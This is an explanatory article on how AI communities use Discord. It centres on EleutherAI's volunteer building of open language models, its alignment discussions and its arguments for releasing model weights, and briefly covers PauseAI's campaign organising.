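# Discord servers in open AI research and AI safety activism

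## What is a Discord server, and why do AI communities gather on them?

Discord is a chat platform where people talk by text, voice and video. Jason Citron and Stanislav Vishnevskiy released it in May 2015 so that friends could talk while playing games together, and most of its users still play games. A Discord server is a community on the platform with its own channels, members, rules and moderators. Despite the name, it is not a computer. The company runs the machines, so users can start a server in a few clicks without any hardware of their own.

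Since 2020, volunteers have used Discord servers to discuss how to keep AI systems safe and to build AI language models, which learn to predict text and can then write it. A prominent example is EleutherAI, a research group that began in July 2020 and organised itself entirely as a Discord server. Discord also hosts campaigners who want to halt the development of more powerful AI, such as PauseAI, an international group that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023.

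### From invite link to first message

A programmer who wants to see what EleutherAI's members are working on starts from an invite link, a web address that admits anyone who opens it to a particular server. Discord describes its ordinary servers as invite-only, but a group can post its link on a public website, and links to "community servers", a type with extra tools for large groups, never expire. Administrators of servers with at least 1,000 members can also apply to list them in Discord's directory, where anyone can join without a link. A public server is one that anyone can join through a posted link or the directory.

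A newcomer registers an account in a browser or an app and picks a username, which doesn't have to resemble their real name. Some servers then show them rules to accept or a few questions about their interests. These steps begin onboarding, the process that turns a new arrival into a participant or volunteer.

Once inside, she sees a list of channels. A channel is one stream of messages within the server, open to all members or only to some. Text channels hold written conversation, usually on one topic each. She can click on a voice channel and start talking to whoever is there, with no ringing, and other members can see that she has joined. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a server with two main types of channel, one for general discussion, from casual chat to technical research, and one for coordinating current projects. New members could immediately read everything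 except a few private channels for administrators and moderators.

Other servers use roles to show newcomers much less. A role is a label that an administrator, a bot or the sign-up process gives a member, and it determines which channels that member can see and use. Administrators can hide a channel from everyone who lacks a certain role, or leave it visible and restrict only who can post. Discord recommends the second option for announcements, so that everyone can read them but only staff can post. Two members of the same server may therefore see quite different channel lists, and the one with the shorter list can't easily tell what is missing.

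Our programmer finds a project channel and posts a question about a piece of training code. A filter may check the message before anyone sees it. Discord says its own filter, AutoMod, has stopped more than 45 million unwanted messages since 2022. Many servers also run bots, which are programs with their own accounts that can greet new members, assign roles, answer commands or post updates from elsewhere. Discord opened its programming interface to outside developers in 2016 and says it has since powered hundreds of thousands of apps.

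If her question starts a longer exchange, somebody may move it into a thread. Drexel University's *Discord -- Threads*, a help page for students, defines threads as "miniature temporary channels" inside another channel. Anyone who can see the parent channel can see a public thread. A private thread is visible only to people someone has added or mentioned, and Discord leaves it out of the server's channel listing. Threads archive themselves, which keeps the channel list short. Discord described the default as 24 hours.

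Moderators deal with messages that break the rules. They are members, usually volunteers, who can delete messages and warn, mute or ban others on the server. Discord expects a community server's moderators to know when to pass a problem to its Trust & Safety team. A server that breaks the company's guidelines can lose its community status and its chance of being listed in the directory.

### Discord beside the alternatives

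In 2020, volunteers organising online could choose from several formats older than Discord. The table compares Discord with a web forum, a subreddit (a topic community on the discussion site Reddit), a mailing list and Slack (a workplace chat product). It shows the usual arrangements, most of which administrators can change.

| Platform | Who can read | Who can post | Do search engines index it? | Cost to the host |
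|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord server | Members with access to the channel | Members whose roles allow it | Not so far; some messages from directory-listed servers are due from mid-December 2026 | Nothing for the core features |
| Web forum | Anyone | Registered users | Yes | Web hosting and upkeep of the software |
| Subreddit | Anyone, if it is public | Reddit users, within the subreddit's rules | Yes, if it is public | Nothing |
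| Mailing list | Subscribers, or anyone if the archive is public | Usually subscribers | Only a public archive | Little or nothing |
| Slack workspace | Invited members | Invited members | No | Free with limits; paid plans charge per user |

The largest practical difference, shown in the first column, is that a stranger can find a forum or subreddit through a search engine, read one answer and leave, but has so far had to join a Discord server to read it. Search brings Reddit enough of its readers that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, discussed "choppy" search referrals with investors (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit’s user base grows to more than 130 million daily actives*). Discord's *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover*, from October 2026, describes the change to the joining requirement that the table notes.

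Slack is the product most similar to Discord, with its own channels and threads, but the two are meant for different users. Slack's paid plans suit an employer with a known number of staff much better than a volunteer group that thousands of people might drop in to look at. BigScience, another project that built an open language model in the same years, used Slack, and according to Phang and colleagues its workspace was invite-only and closed to people outside the project. EleutherAI's members wanted spectators, which was easier to arrange on Discord.

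### Why volunteers chose it

Phang and colleagues, who were EleutherAI members, describe how working on Discord helped the group but say little about how the founders chose it. Part of the explanation therefore has to rest on the platform's features.

Price is the simplest reason. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Discord offers its core communication features free to any number of users and makes money from subscriptions. Advertising is a growing source of revenue. Lee (2026), in *Discord expands ad business with new Ads Manager and mobile-first Video Quests*, reported that the company would let smaller advertisers buy their own campaigns from early 2027, including video ads that users watch for 15 seconds in return for virtual currency. Neither source of revenue requires the person who starts a server to pay. This probably suited EleutherAI, whose participants worked unpaid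 and trained models on computing time from sponsors.

Chat is also fast, so a half-formed idea can get a reply within minutes, while a forum post might wait a day and a paper months. Phang and colleagues report that discussions at EleutherAI quickly led to experiments, and that people took the discussions more seriously because they knew this. Nearly all of the discussion was in writing, so members on opposite sides of the world could also read an exchange hours later and continue it.

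Discord also lets people take part under pseudonyms. Other members see a username and whatever its owner chooses to add, so a hobbyist can join a technical argument without first presenting a degree or naming an employer. This mattered for EleutherAI, whose early members were mostly software engineers, machine learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. It had no formal membership, and people belonged if they considered themselves to belong. Phang and colleagues recall people with little computer science background leading projects or making central contributions within weeks, though this is anecdotal and they give no count.

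Many of these people probably had Discord accounts already, from gaming. One account works on every server, so an existing user can join an AI community with a single click. Phang and colleagues attribute the server's lighthearted tone partly to Discord's association with games. They argue that the tone made researchers readier to share implementation details, conjectures with only partial support, and negative results, which academic papers tend to leave out. This is plausible, but it is the organisers' own impression of their group, and young volunteers might have been just as informal on Slack.

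Voice chat seems to have been less important than text. EleutherAI used voice for reading groups, AI safety discussions and a casual weekly chat, and did almost everything else in text. Automation is more obviously useful to a group that regularly takes in newcomers. At PauseAI, an automated message alerts the onboarding team whenever someone signs up to volunteer on the website or on Discord.

### The company and its age checks in late 2026

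Discord reports more than 90 million daily users, over 90% of whom play video games. Bloomberg's *Chat Platform Discord Is Said to File Confidentially for IPO* (2026) reports more than 200 million monthly users, citing a company statement from December 2025. These totals cover the whole platform, and AI servers can only be a very small part of them. The company describes its purpose almost entirely in terms of games, so AI researchers and campaigners depend on a product whose owner is mainly focused on gamers.

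Discord Inc., a private company in San Francisco, owns the platform. Humam Sakhnini, who previously held senior posts at the games companies Activision Blizzard and King, became chief executive in April 2025, when Citron moved to the board. Vishnevskiy remains chief technology officer. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Discord had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The company had not released a public prospectus by the time of Moraru's trade-press profile, *Discord*, which put its private valuation at roughly $7 billion to $8.5 billion, down from $15 billion.

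Discord changed its age rules in September 2026. It had announced worldwide age checks earlier in the year but delayed them because of privacy concerns, according to Telecompaper's *Discord rolls out age checks with new verification options*. Under the revised system, Discord expects that more than 90% of users will never have to confirm their age. It instead estimates a user's age group from signals such as how long the account has existed and what kinds of servers it belongs to. Discord says it does not look at messages or calls to do this.

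The estimate puts each account in one of three groups. Adults (18 and over) notice no change. Teenagers from 13 to 17 lose access to content, spaces and settings for adults. New accounts and others that Discord knows too little about stay "unconfirmed", with some of the same limits, until it has enough information. An adult in the wrong group can correct the mistake with a credit card, an age range from Apple's or Google's app store, or one of several other methods, depending on region and device.

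The effect on AI communities looks modest. Teenagers and people with new accounts can still take part in any server without an age restriction. Pseudonymous users have the most reason to care if they need an age-restricted space and the system fails to recognise them as adults, since some ways to confirm their age involve a bank card or an identity document. Discord says it never sees the card details, which go through an outside firm to the payment processor Stripe, and that other members cannot see anyone's age group.

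### Two uses: research and campaigning

The research servers developed around one model, GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could attempt a new task after seeing just a few examples, with no further training. OpenAI published a description of the method but kept the model on its own machines and sold access to it, so outsiders could not inspect its workings or run it themselves.

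EleutherAI's first goal was to replicate GPT-3, which meant building a comparable model, because GPT-3's maker had published the method but not the model. The replication was to be an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The volunteers wanted people to be able to study it, partly so that the dangers of the technology would not stay hidden inside companies.

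Alignment is safety research on making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Interpretability, another kind of safety research, studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. It generally requires access to the model's parameters, which is one reason a safety researcher might welcome an open-weight model. People with worse intentions can download the same model, and alignment researchers have disagreed about whether the benefits justify that risk. EleutherAI discussed alignment from the start, in the same server where its members were building models.

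This kind of research server produces code, datasets, models and papers, which outsiders can test without reading the chat. It can also accommodate many silent members with little difficulty. Phang and colleagues considered it a strength that many people at EleutherAI joined no project and came just to talk.

Campaign servers exist to get people to do things elsewhere, such as attend a protest, hand out flyers or write to a politician. PauseAI says that most of its coordination happens on Discord, but it seeks results in parliaments and newspapers, which are much harder to trace back to a conversation. It also has less use for people who only watch. When somebody volunteers, a member of the onboarding team invites them to a one-on-one call and asks them to join a team, help a local group or start one.

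## How did volunteers on a Discord server build open language models?

Between March 2021 and February 2022, EleutherAI's volunteers released four language models, using computing time that Google and the cloud company CoreWeave donated. The largest had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of the 175 billion in GPT-3, the OpenAI model they had set out to replicate. Members wrote most of this history themselves, in papers and blog posts where they are frank about bugs and delays but also clearly fond of the group.

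### A joke on somebody else's server

In mid-2020, Connor Leahy was a regular on a machine learning server owned by Shawn Presser, another AI enthusiast. Leahy had already tried to replicate GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, as a personal project. Then he saw a paper that made training much larger models look almost feasible. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast interview with Leahy, he wrote, "let's give OpenAI a run for their money like the good ol' days". Another member replied, "this but unironically", according to EleutherAI's (2021) retrospective on its first year.

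Leahy was joking, but he had access to computing power that most hobbyists lacked. Training a language model means having it predict the next fragment of a text, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. A model of GPT-3's size repeats this for hundreds of billions of fragments, which is far beyond any home computer. Google lends researchers tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for this kind of arithmetic, through its TPU Research Cloud programme. Leahy still had a generous allocation from his work on GPT-2.

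The enthusiasts soon filled Presser's text-AI channels with their plans. In July 2020 they opened their own server, LibreAI, and shortly afterwards renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Leahy had asked the members for names, received plenty of suggestions but few votes, and chose a name suggested by a member called goolulusaurs. EleutherAI counts Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. By their own account, they did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

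Their first obstacle was software. To use the TPUs they had to write their code with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and the models they wanted were so large that they also needed a more obscure add-on, Mesh TensorFlow. The retrospective reproduces some of Black's complaints about it from the chat. A worse problem was a shortage of chips. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the team had concluded that even Google's generous allocation could not train a model like GPT-3 in under two years.

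### Collecting 800 gigabytes of text

A replication also needed training data. OpenAI had only partly described GPT-3's data and had not released it, so members assembled their own collection and called it the Pile. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 datasets, 14 of which they had created themselves.

The largest part, at 227 gibibytes, was ordinary web pages, which the team extracted and filtered from a public archive called Common Crawl. The rest included biomedical articles, computer code, court opinions, patents, proceedings of the European Parliament, years of chat from help channels for the Ubuntu operating system, and the emails of Enron, the failed energy company. The team wanted variety because earlier research suggested that a model trained on many kinds of text handles new kinds better. The team also repeated the sources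 it considered best. One full pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times, for example, and comes to about 1,254 gibibytes.

Much of this work was tedious. Laurence Golding, a web developer, recalls in the retrospective that he was bored, found the server by chance through a Reddit post and spent a month scraping and processing data. Presser, whose server had hosted the original joke, supplied Books3, about 101 gibibytes of books from a private file-sharing site. The Pile has since drawn heavy criticism for including copyrighted books.

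To test whether the variety helped, Gao and colleagues trained models of about GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two collections drawn only from Common Crawl. The Pile models predicted text from every part of the Pile better, as expected, since they had trained on similar text. They also did better on separate language tests, which is stronger evidence that the extra work was worthwhile.

The paper appeared on January 1, 2021, with 12 authors. It gave EleutherAI its first product that other researchers could use, and the group had made it without many chips.

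### Four models on donated chips

The next day EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, would provide enough graphics processors (GPUs) to train a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, the group would thank the company prominently, publish the model's weights (the trained parameters) and make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who became one of the group's leaders, told the server that neither side would pay the other and that EleutherAI had already planned to publish the weights and make the smaller version. CoreWeave wanted an open model that its customers could use. VentureBeat reported that the team hoped to deliver one as soon as August 2021.

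Google's TPUs and CoreWeave's GPUs needed different code, so one group at EleutherAI began writing GPT-NeoX, a new codebase for GPUs. Meanwhile, members used the existing TPU code to train two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, named for their size in billions of parameters. Members thought of these models as practice for something far larger and released them only on 21 March 2021, months after finishing them. The response surprised them, and by July people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

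GPT-J-6B followed in June 2021, again trained on Google's chips, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, trained on CoreWeave's. EleutherAI reported the donations in chips, hours and electricity, not in dollars. The table shows what each model used, including its total training computation as a share of that used for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Model | Released | Donated computing | Training arithmetic, as a share of GPT-3's |
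|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | March 2021 | Google TPUs | About 1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | Google TPUs | About 2% |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | A Google TPU v3-256 pod for about five weeks | About 5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs from CoreWeave for 1,830 hours | About 18% (estimate) |

The first three shares come from GPT-J's model card, a technical description on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The last relies on a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. This rule gives results very close to the card's figures for GPT-J and GPT-3.

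OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes, so each EleutherAI model can be compared with a version of similar size, which is fairer than comparing them all with the largest. GPT-Neo 2.7B was clearly worse than OpenAI's model of the same size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it scored 62.2% against 67.1%, even though its training had used more computation. GPT-J nearly closed that gap, scoring 69.7% against 70.3% for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. On the other three tests in its model card, it was slightly ahead on one and slightly behind on two. InfoQ (2021), a news site for software developers, also described the two as similar in accuracy.

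The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored well above GPT-J, with 76.2% on LAMBADA. According to the model card, some of the GPT-3 scores are OpenAI's own, from a slightly different testing method, and both groups' training data may have contained some of the test questions. GPT-J was thus a fairly good replication of one of the smaller GPT-3 models.

GPT-NeoX-20B was a harder engineering problem because the model and the working data for its training did not fit on one GPU. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe in *GPT-NeoX-20B* how they divided the work among 12 machines with eight GPUs each. Each machine held one copy of the model, split across its GPUs, which kept the heaviest traffic between chips inside a single machine. The 12 copies processed different text at the same time and then pooled their adjustments.

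The training run used 43.92 megawatt-hours of electricity. Experiments and testing brought the total to about 66 megawatt-hours. The team estimated that this caused just under 35 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

The team lacked the resources for practice runs at full size, so it borrowed most of its settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, between those of OpenAI's 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models. Black and colleagues concede that their settings were almost certainly not the best. They also discovered a coding oversight in the model's design too late to restart training, though later small-scale experiments suggested that it made no difference.

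GPT-NeoX-20B generally performed between the smaller GPT-3 models and the largest. Given no examples, it scored 72.0% on LAMBADA in the team's own tests, against 75.2% for the largest GPT-3. The gap was much wider on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, at 25.9% against 40.9%. It beat the largest GPT-3 at subtracting two-digit numbers but not at adding them. Examples helped it a great deal. After seeing five worked additions, it got 99% of two-digit sums right, up from 57%. The team could not afford to run the five-example tests on GPT-3, so it could not say whether GPT-3 would have improved as much.

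EleutherAI's members often compare the size of their models with that of other open models available at the time. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman said that three of them had each been the largest open-source language model in the world on release. Phang and colleagues, the members whose 2022 paper describes how the group worked, limit the claim to English models of GPT-3's general design. Even the narrower claim requires excluding Megatron-11B, a larger model that was already public when GPT-J came out. Phang and colleagues exclude it because it performed worse than much smaller models, and Black and colleagues could not get its released code to work. With these qualifications the claim seems fair, and researchers who wanted to inspect a large model in 2021 had very few to choose from.

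Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, found it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing for these replications without really acknowledging it. Clark wondered whether the company wanted language models to spread across the open internet. EleutherAI, by contrast, had published its reasons for releasing models, though other alignment researchers disputed them.

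### From a message to a release

EleutherAI had no managers to commission projects. According to Phang and colleagues, a project began when a member wanted to answer a question or build something, often because of a new paper or unfinished work from an earlier project. That person usually ran the first experiments alone. If others became interested, the member recruited some of them as collaborators. Once the plan was specific enough, they could ask to use the group's shared chips, and the project might also get its own channel. When the project was finished, someone announced it to the whole server.

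GPT-J is an example of how this worked. In the spring of 2021 the GPT-NeoX code was nearly ready, but there was a global GPU shortage and CoreWeave did not yet have the hardware. Meanwhile, some of the Google TPUs were unused. A member named Ben Wang wrote a new codebase for them, Mesh Transformer JAX, which used a more convenient Google library instead of Mesh TensorFlow. When Black announced the GPT-Neo release on 21 March, he mentioned that Wang "and co" were already working on this code.

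Other people joined for particular jobs, and Wang thanks five of them in the notes on the code, a copy of which is on ecosyste.ms. Aran Komatsuzaki advised on experiment design and wrote the blog posts. James Bradbury helped with debugging, and Gao tested the models that GPT-J would be compared with. Janko Prester built the front end of a demonstration website, and Golding, the web developer who had scraped data for the Pile, added some features to it.

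The training run then took about five weeks on the shared TPUs. In June Wang announced the model to everyone on the server, with links to the code, the demonstration and a notebook for trying the model in a browser. The project's own channel, #gpt-j, opened at the same time for questions and discussion, so it mainly served people who wanted to use the finished model.

A project like this suited volunteers because much of the work could be divided into tasks that one person could do alone. Prester, a front-end engineer, could make a web page without knowing how to split a model across hundreds of processor cores. The central engineering was harder to share. GPT-NeoX-20B had 17 authors, but according to the paper's list of contributions, Black was the lead developer and worked on four of the five engineering tasks, while Biderman was lead scientist and project manager.

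Seven of the 12 people who wrote the Pile paper also co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper a little over a year later. Author lists omit people who helped in smaller ways, but these two suggest that a small and fairly stable core did much of the work on a server that anyone could join.

### Research in public by default

EleutherAI's members discussed research in open channels unless they had a reason not to, whereas most research groups discuss their work privately and publish the results. The group had no formal membership, which fit this rule because nobody needed to be admitted to a project before reading about it. Phang and colleagues compare the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people working.

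They claim several benefits. A newcomer could search old conversations to learn how a project got to its current state, then start helping without a formal introduction. Researchers with similar problems elsewhere dropped in and offered advice from their own work. Project channels also served as an informal newsletter, so somebody reading out of curiosity might notice a bug or offer a missing skill. They liken this to open-source software, where many people looking at the same code are more likely to find its faults.

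In 2021, members of the server's #art channel were generating pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a caption. One member noticed that adding "3d render" to a description improved the picture and guessed that "unreal engine", the name of a video game graphics system, might work even better. It did, apparently because CLIP had learned from many high-quality images with those words in their captions, and the trick became widely known. Members could try such ideas immediately because a bot on the server generated images using some of the group's unused GPUs. The bot had produced more than 35,000 images by July 2021.

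Eric Hallahan joined the group as an undergraduate. He began as a "lurker", someone who reads without posting, and stayed because he thought it could not hurt. Within about five months he was helping with the early development of GPT-NeoX, writing papers and maintaining the website. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper names him as one of its three lead authors. This probably would not have happened at a company that closed its research chat to outsiders.

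But Phang and colleagues were describing their own group, and their evidence is mostly anecdotal. People like Hallahan appear in the retrospective because they stayed. The retrospective contains no testimony from people who read the channels for a week, felt lost and left, and neither source includes a count of the newcomers who contributed to a project. Openness was also only one of EleutherAI's advantages. The group had free chips and an obvious goal that very few others were pursuing in public, and many people were stuck at home during the pandemic.

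BigScience, a roughly comparable project, used a closed Slack workspace and produced BLOOM, a larger open model than any EleutherAI has trained, so a public chat was evidently not necessary for building one. Some EleutherAI members contributed to BLOOM. The public chat may have mattered more for who took part, because it let people without credentials or contacts prove themselves by doing useful work.

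Phang and colleagues worried that the rule could let other researchers take ideas from the channels without giving credit, and that members could discuss something dangerous in public before anyone had considered the risk. They decided that the benefits outweighed these problems. The group reviewed its major releases carefully, but it could not check every conversation as closely and relied on members' judgement.

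### Where volunteering fell short

Volunteers could join and leave easily. Phang and colleagues report that members who began a project with enthusiasm often drifted away from it. Some never delivered the work they had taken on, and others delivered it very late, which slowed everyone else down. They give no figures, and a drop-out rate would be difficult to calculate for a group without formal membership.

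There is little evidence that the dull jobs suffered most. Phang and colleagues do not say which kinds of work went undone, and volunteers finished collecting the Pile, which took months of tedious work. GPT-Neo is a better example of neglect. It sat in storage for months after training was complete because members were more interested in fixing the code for bigger models than in publishing what they had. Black and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test GPT-NeoX-20B's ability to write code, although they had made many design choices with code in mind, and that they did not remove duplicate documents from its training data. They mostly blame these gaps on cost and a shortage of computing power rather than a lack of willing people.

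EleutherAI's largest failure was not reaching its original goal of replicating the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which an early version of the "About" page on its website called the group's flagship project. By July 2021, members had code that they believed could train a model of that size and were waiting for hardware. They had hoped to have the model by August, but they did not. The model they released in February 2022 had 20 billion parameters, and a year later EleutherAI still called it their largest to date.

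Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that "whoever has the biggest computer will make the biggest model". GPT-3's training took roughly five and a half times as much computation as GPT-NeoX-20B's. On the same 96 GPUs, at the same efficiency, it would have lasted about 415 days, compared with 76 for the smaller model. Failed runs would have added to that, and a larger model is harder to run efficiently. EleutherAI needed several times more chips, a problem more volunteers could not have solved, and it depended on a donor that was struggling to obtain them.

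The goal also became less urgent because by 2023 other organisations were releasing large models that outsiders could study. The group could then turn to the research it had wanted the models for.

### The institute since 2023

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute. It said the main reason was members' lack of time. Many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or founded organisations, and those who remained were trying to do advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week. EleutherAI called this unsustainable for most contributors and the biggest obstacle to what it could accomplish. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an alignment company, though Leahy joined the new institute's board.

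EleutherAI's success made it harder to keep volunteers. Those who learned to train large models there gained a skill that companies would pay very well for. Shivanshu Purohit, who joined after hearing about the project in another Discord server, credited friends at EleutherAI with helping him find his first stable job. Paying salaries helped but did not solve the problem. In *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025), Biderman described employees whose pay had tripled or quadrupled when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired them away.

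Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner ran the new institute on donations and grants. Its backers have included the foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. At its launch, EleutherAI reported that more than 20 regular contributors were now doing research full-time. It promised to keep the server open and the research public.

According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, the researchers planned to study interpretability, alignment, ethics and evaluation instead of developing new models. The institute kept training models, but for a different purpose. Later in 2023 it released Pythia, a set of models with intermediate versions from throughout their training and a record of the order in which they processed their data. Researchers can use these to study how a model's abilities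 develop, which does not require an especially large model. The institute has since released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, and has not tried to compete with the companies on model size.

By late 2026 EleutherAI employed 15 people, some of them part-time, and about a dozen volunteers and outside collaborators regularly worked with them. The staff appears to be smaller than in 2023, although the earlier figure may have included people the institute did not employ. EleutherAI reports more than 200 papers and 100 million downloads of its models, but the download count includes repeat downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many people use them.

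The institute still operates mainly through its public Discord server, where staff and volunteers discuss research and coordinate projects. It makes little distinction there between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions, but asks people who come to learn about AI research to mostly observe.

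## Did discussing alignment beside model building help AI safety?

EleutherAI's server probably did help safety research, mainly by giving researchers models whose internals they could study and by introducing people who went on to work on alignment. The size of the benefit is much harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from the group's own members and it is unclear how much their models, data and code also sped up ordinary AI development, which many alignment researchers consider harmful.

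### The alignment channels

At first the server had one channel for alignment. According to EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, many core members thought the subject was important but mostly chatted about it while working on other projects. The channel eventually became many, each for a different part of the field, and alignment became the main concern of much of the leadership.

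Members discussed interpretability, but also subjects as abstract as infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes that contain unlimited amounts of good. EleutherAI's retrospective on its second year reproduces a message from a member called AI_WAIFU about an agent that wants as many catgirls as possible. If one universe it might inhabit offers an infinite supply, that universe outweighs all the others in its calculations, and the agent can no longer compare its options sensibly. AI_WAIFU suggested scoring each possible universe separately, from 0 for the worst result the agent could bring about there to 1 for the best, and then weighting the scores by how likely each universe was, so that finite and infinite universes would both count. AI_WAIFU admitted to not having proved anything.

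Discussion like this had little to do with the models that other members were training in other channels, and the mixture could be unsettling. EleutherAI's first retrospective quoted a member called Zermelane, who found the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place" because people went so happily from a good benchmark result to how AI would take the Earth apart.

The reading groups were more structured. One introduced newer members to alignment with a modified version of a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. Another looked for new interpretability papers and invited their authors to present them. EleutherAI thought these groups were probably its most notable success in alignment education, but it gave no attendance figures and did not say what participants did next. Some members also won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting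 a model to report what it knows. These awards are slightly better evidence than EleutherAI's own assessment, because the judges were not members reviewing their own group.

In June 2021 Leo Gao, one of the founders, published *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021), which the group called its first contribution to the wider alignment community. Gao reasoned that people write text about the world, so a model that predicted text perfectly would have to model both the people and the world. Earlier experiments had shown that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computing power. Gao imagined two ways this trend might end. Models might use up their capacity on easy patterns, such as grammar and the names of towns, and never reason well enough to be dangerous. Or they might run out of easy patterns, and then their reasoning would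 improve suddenly, with very little warning.

Gao then reviewed several ways to align a model of the second kind. The most ambitious was to find a representation of human values inside the model, extract it, and use it in training. Gao gave this roughly a 10% chance of working, and warned that the post was mostly intuition and would probably turn out to be wrong within a year. Language models have since become very capable, but developers have also added training beyond text prediction, so their progress is not a clean test of Gao's two scenarios.

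The post is more useful as evidence of how model building affected the alignment discussion. Gao wrote it after realising that EleutherAI's members had picked up a lot of unwritten knowledge about large models that other alignment researchers might lack. This is a fairly direct example of the two activities helping each other, but a small one, since it is a single post with 11 comments.

### Safety research that needs large models

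EleutherAI feared dangerous AI, so it had to explain why it was building a copy of GPT-3 to give away. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), it acknowledged a trade-off but was "quite certain" that release would do more good than harm.

EleutherAI's main reason for releasing a large model was that some important safety research requires one. Members thought the first AI to transform society might be little more than a bigger version of GPT-3. Some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in larger models, and interpretability researchers need access to a model's parameters. GPT-3 had existed for a year without causing a catastrophe, so EleutherAI considered models of that size safe to study. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. The volunteers could not have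 built a model that large, since it would have been about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3.

Black and colleagues gave much the same reason for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, and safety researchers did use the models. Connor Leahy, another of the founders, has pointed to David Bau's laboratory, which used GPT-J in work on eliciting and editing a model's knowledge, and to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that used the GPT-Neo models. Researchers who wanted open weights in mid-2021 had few alternatives. Meta released OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3, about 11 months after GPT-J, and researchers had to apply for access.

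The claim that the models had to be large is weaker. Leahy recalled alignment researchers asking why GPT-2 wasn't enough and challenging him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. He said he could name three, but that this missed the point, which was to study large models very closely and see what turned up.

EleutherAI also offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time it wrote its second retrospective. Pythia, a later set of smaller models with a full record of their training, drew much more interest. Within a week, two papers had cited it and about a dozen people had written to the group. Researchers seem to have cared more about open weights and a well-documented training process than about size.

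### Was the damage already done?

EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that building such a model was fairly simple, so anyone with enough money could do it, and several companies already had similar projects. EleutherAI expected a very small share of dangerous actors to cause almost all of the harm. It thought that keeping the technology from them was futile, because if volunteers could build such a model in their free time, just about anyone could.

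The 99% figure was rhetorical, with no calculation behind it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, provides a reasonable test of the idea. It concludes that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory at the time, had a better model by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper and before EleutherAI had released any model. The leading laboratories already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not known that such a model would be so useful. This evidence fits EleutherAI's argument well.

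It fits everyone else badly. The first successful replication of GPT-3 took 23 months and came from Meta. EleutherAI's volunteers tried and failed, which is evidence against the claim that just about anyone could do it. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after the paper, every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one. It estimated that computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy.

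Publishing the weights removes most of that cost. Rethink Priorities estimated that a very strong computer science graduate could set up BLOOM, an open model about as large as GPT-3, within three months and then generate 150 million words for about $240 of computing. The same amount of text from OpenAI's paid service cost about $4,000, and OpenAI could see who was requesting it.

The argument therefore depends on who the dangerous people are. A government or a rich company could learn what it needed from the GPT-3 paper, but someone with a few hundred dollars needed the weights. EleutherAI assumed in 2021 that governments and rich companies mattered far more, but in its recent work on biological risk it focuses much more on people with little money.

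### Secrecy as security

EleutherAI also argued that withholding language models would not protect society from lies and manipulation. It compared the models to Photoshop, which people learned to live with instead of banning. Troll farms were already cheap, and social networks' recommendation systems already spread disinformation. In its view, companies that sold access to a model but kept the weights private were claiming credit for safety while giving up almost nothing. It added that researchers needed to study the attacks to develop defences.

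Secrecy has worked better than this suggests, at least for a time. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the paper on its rival model for nine. It judged that both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though it did not calculate by how much. A delay of a few months could give defenders time to prepare.

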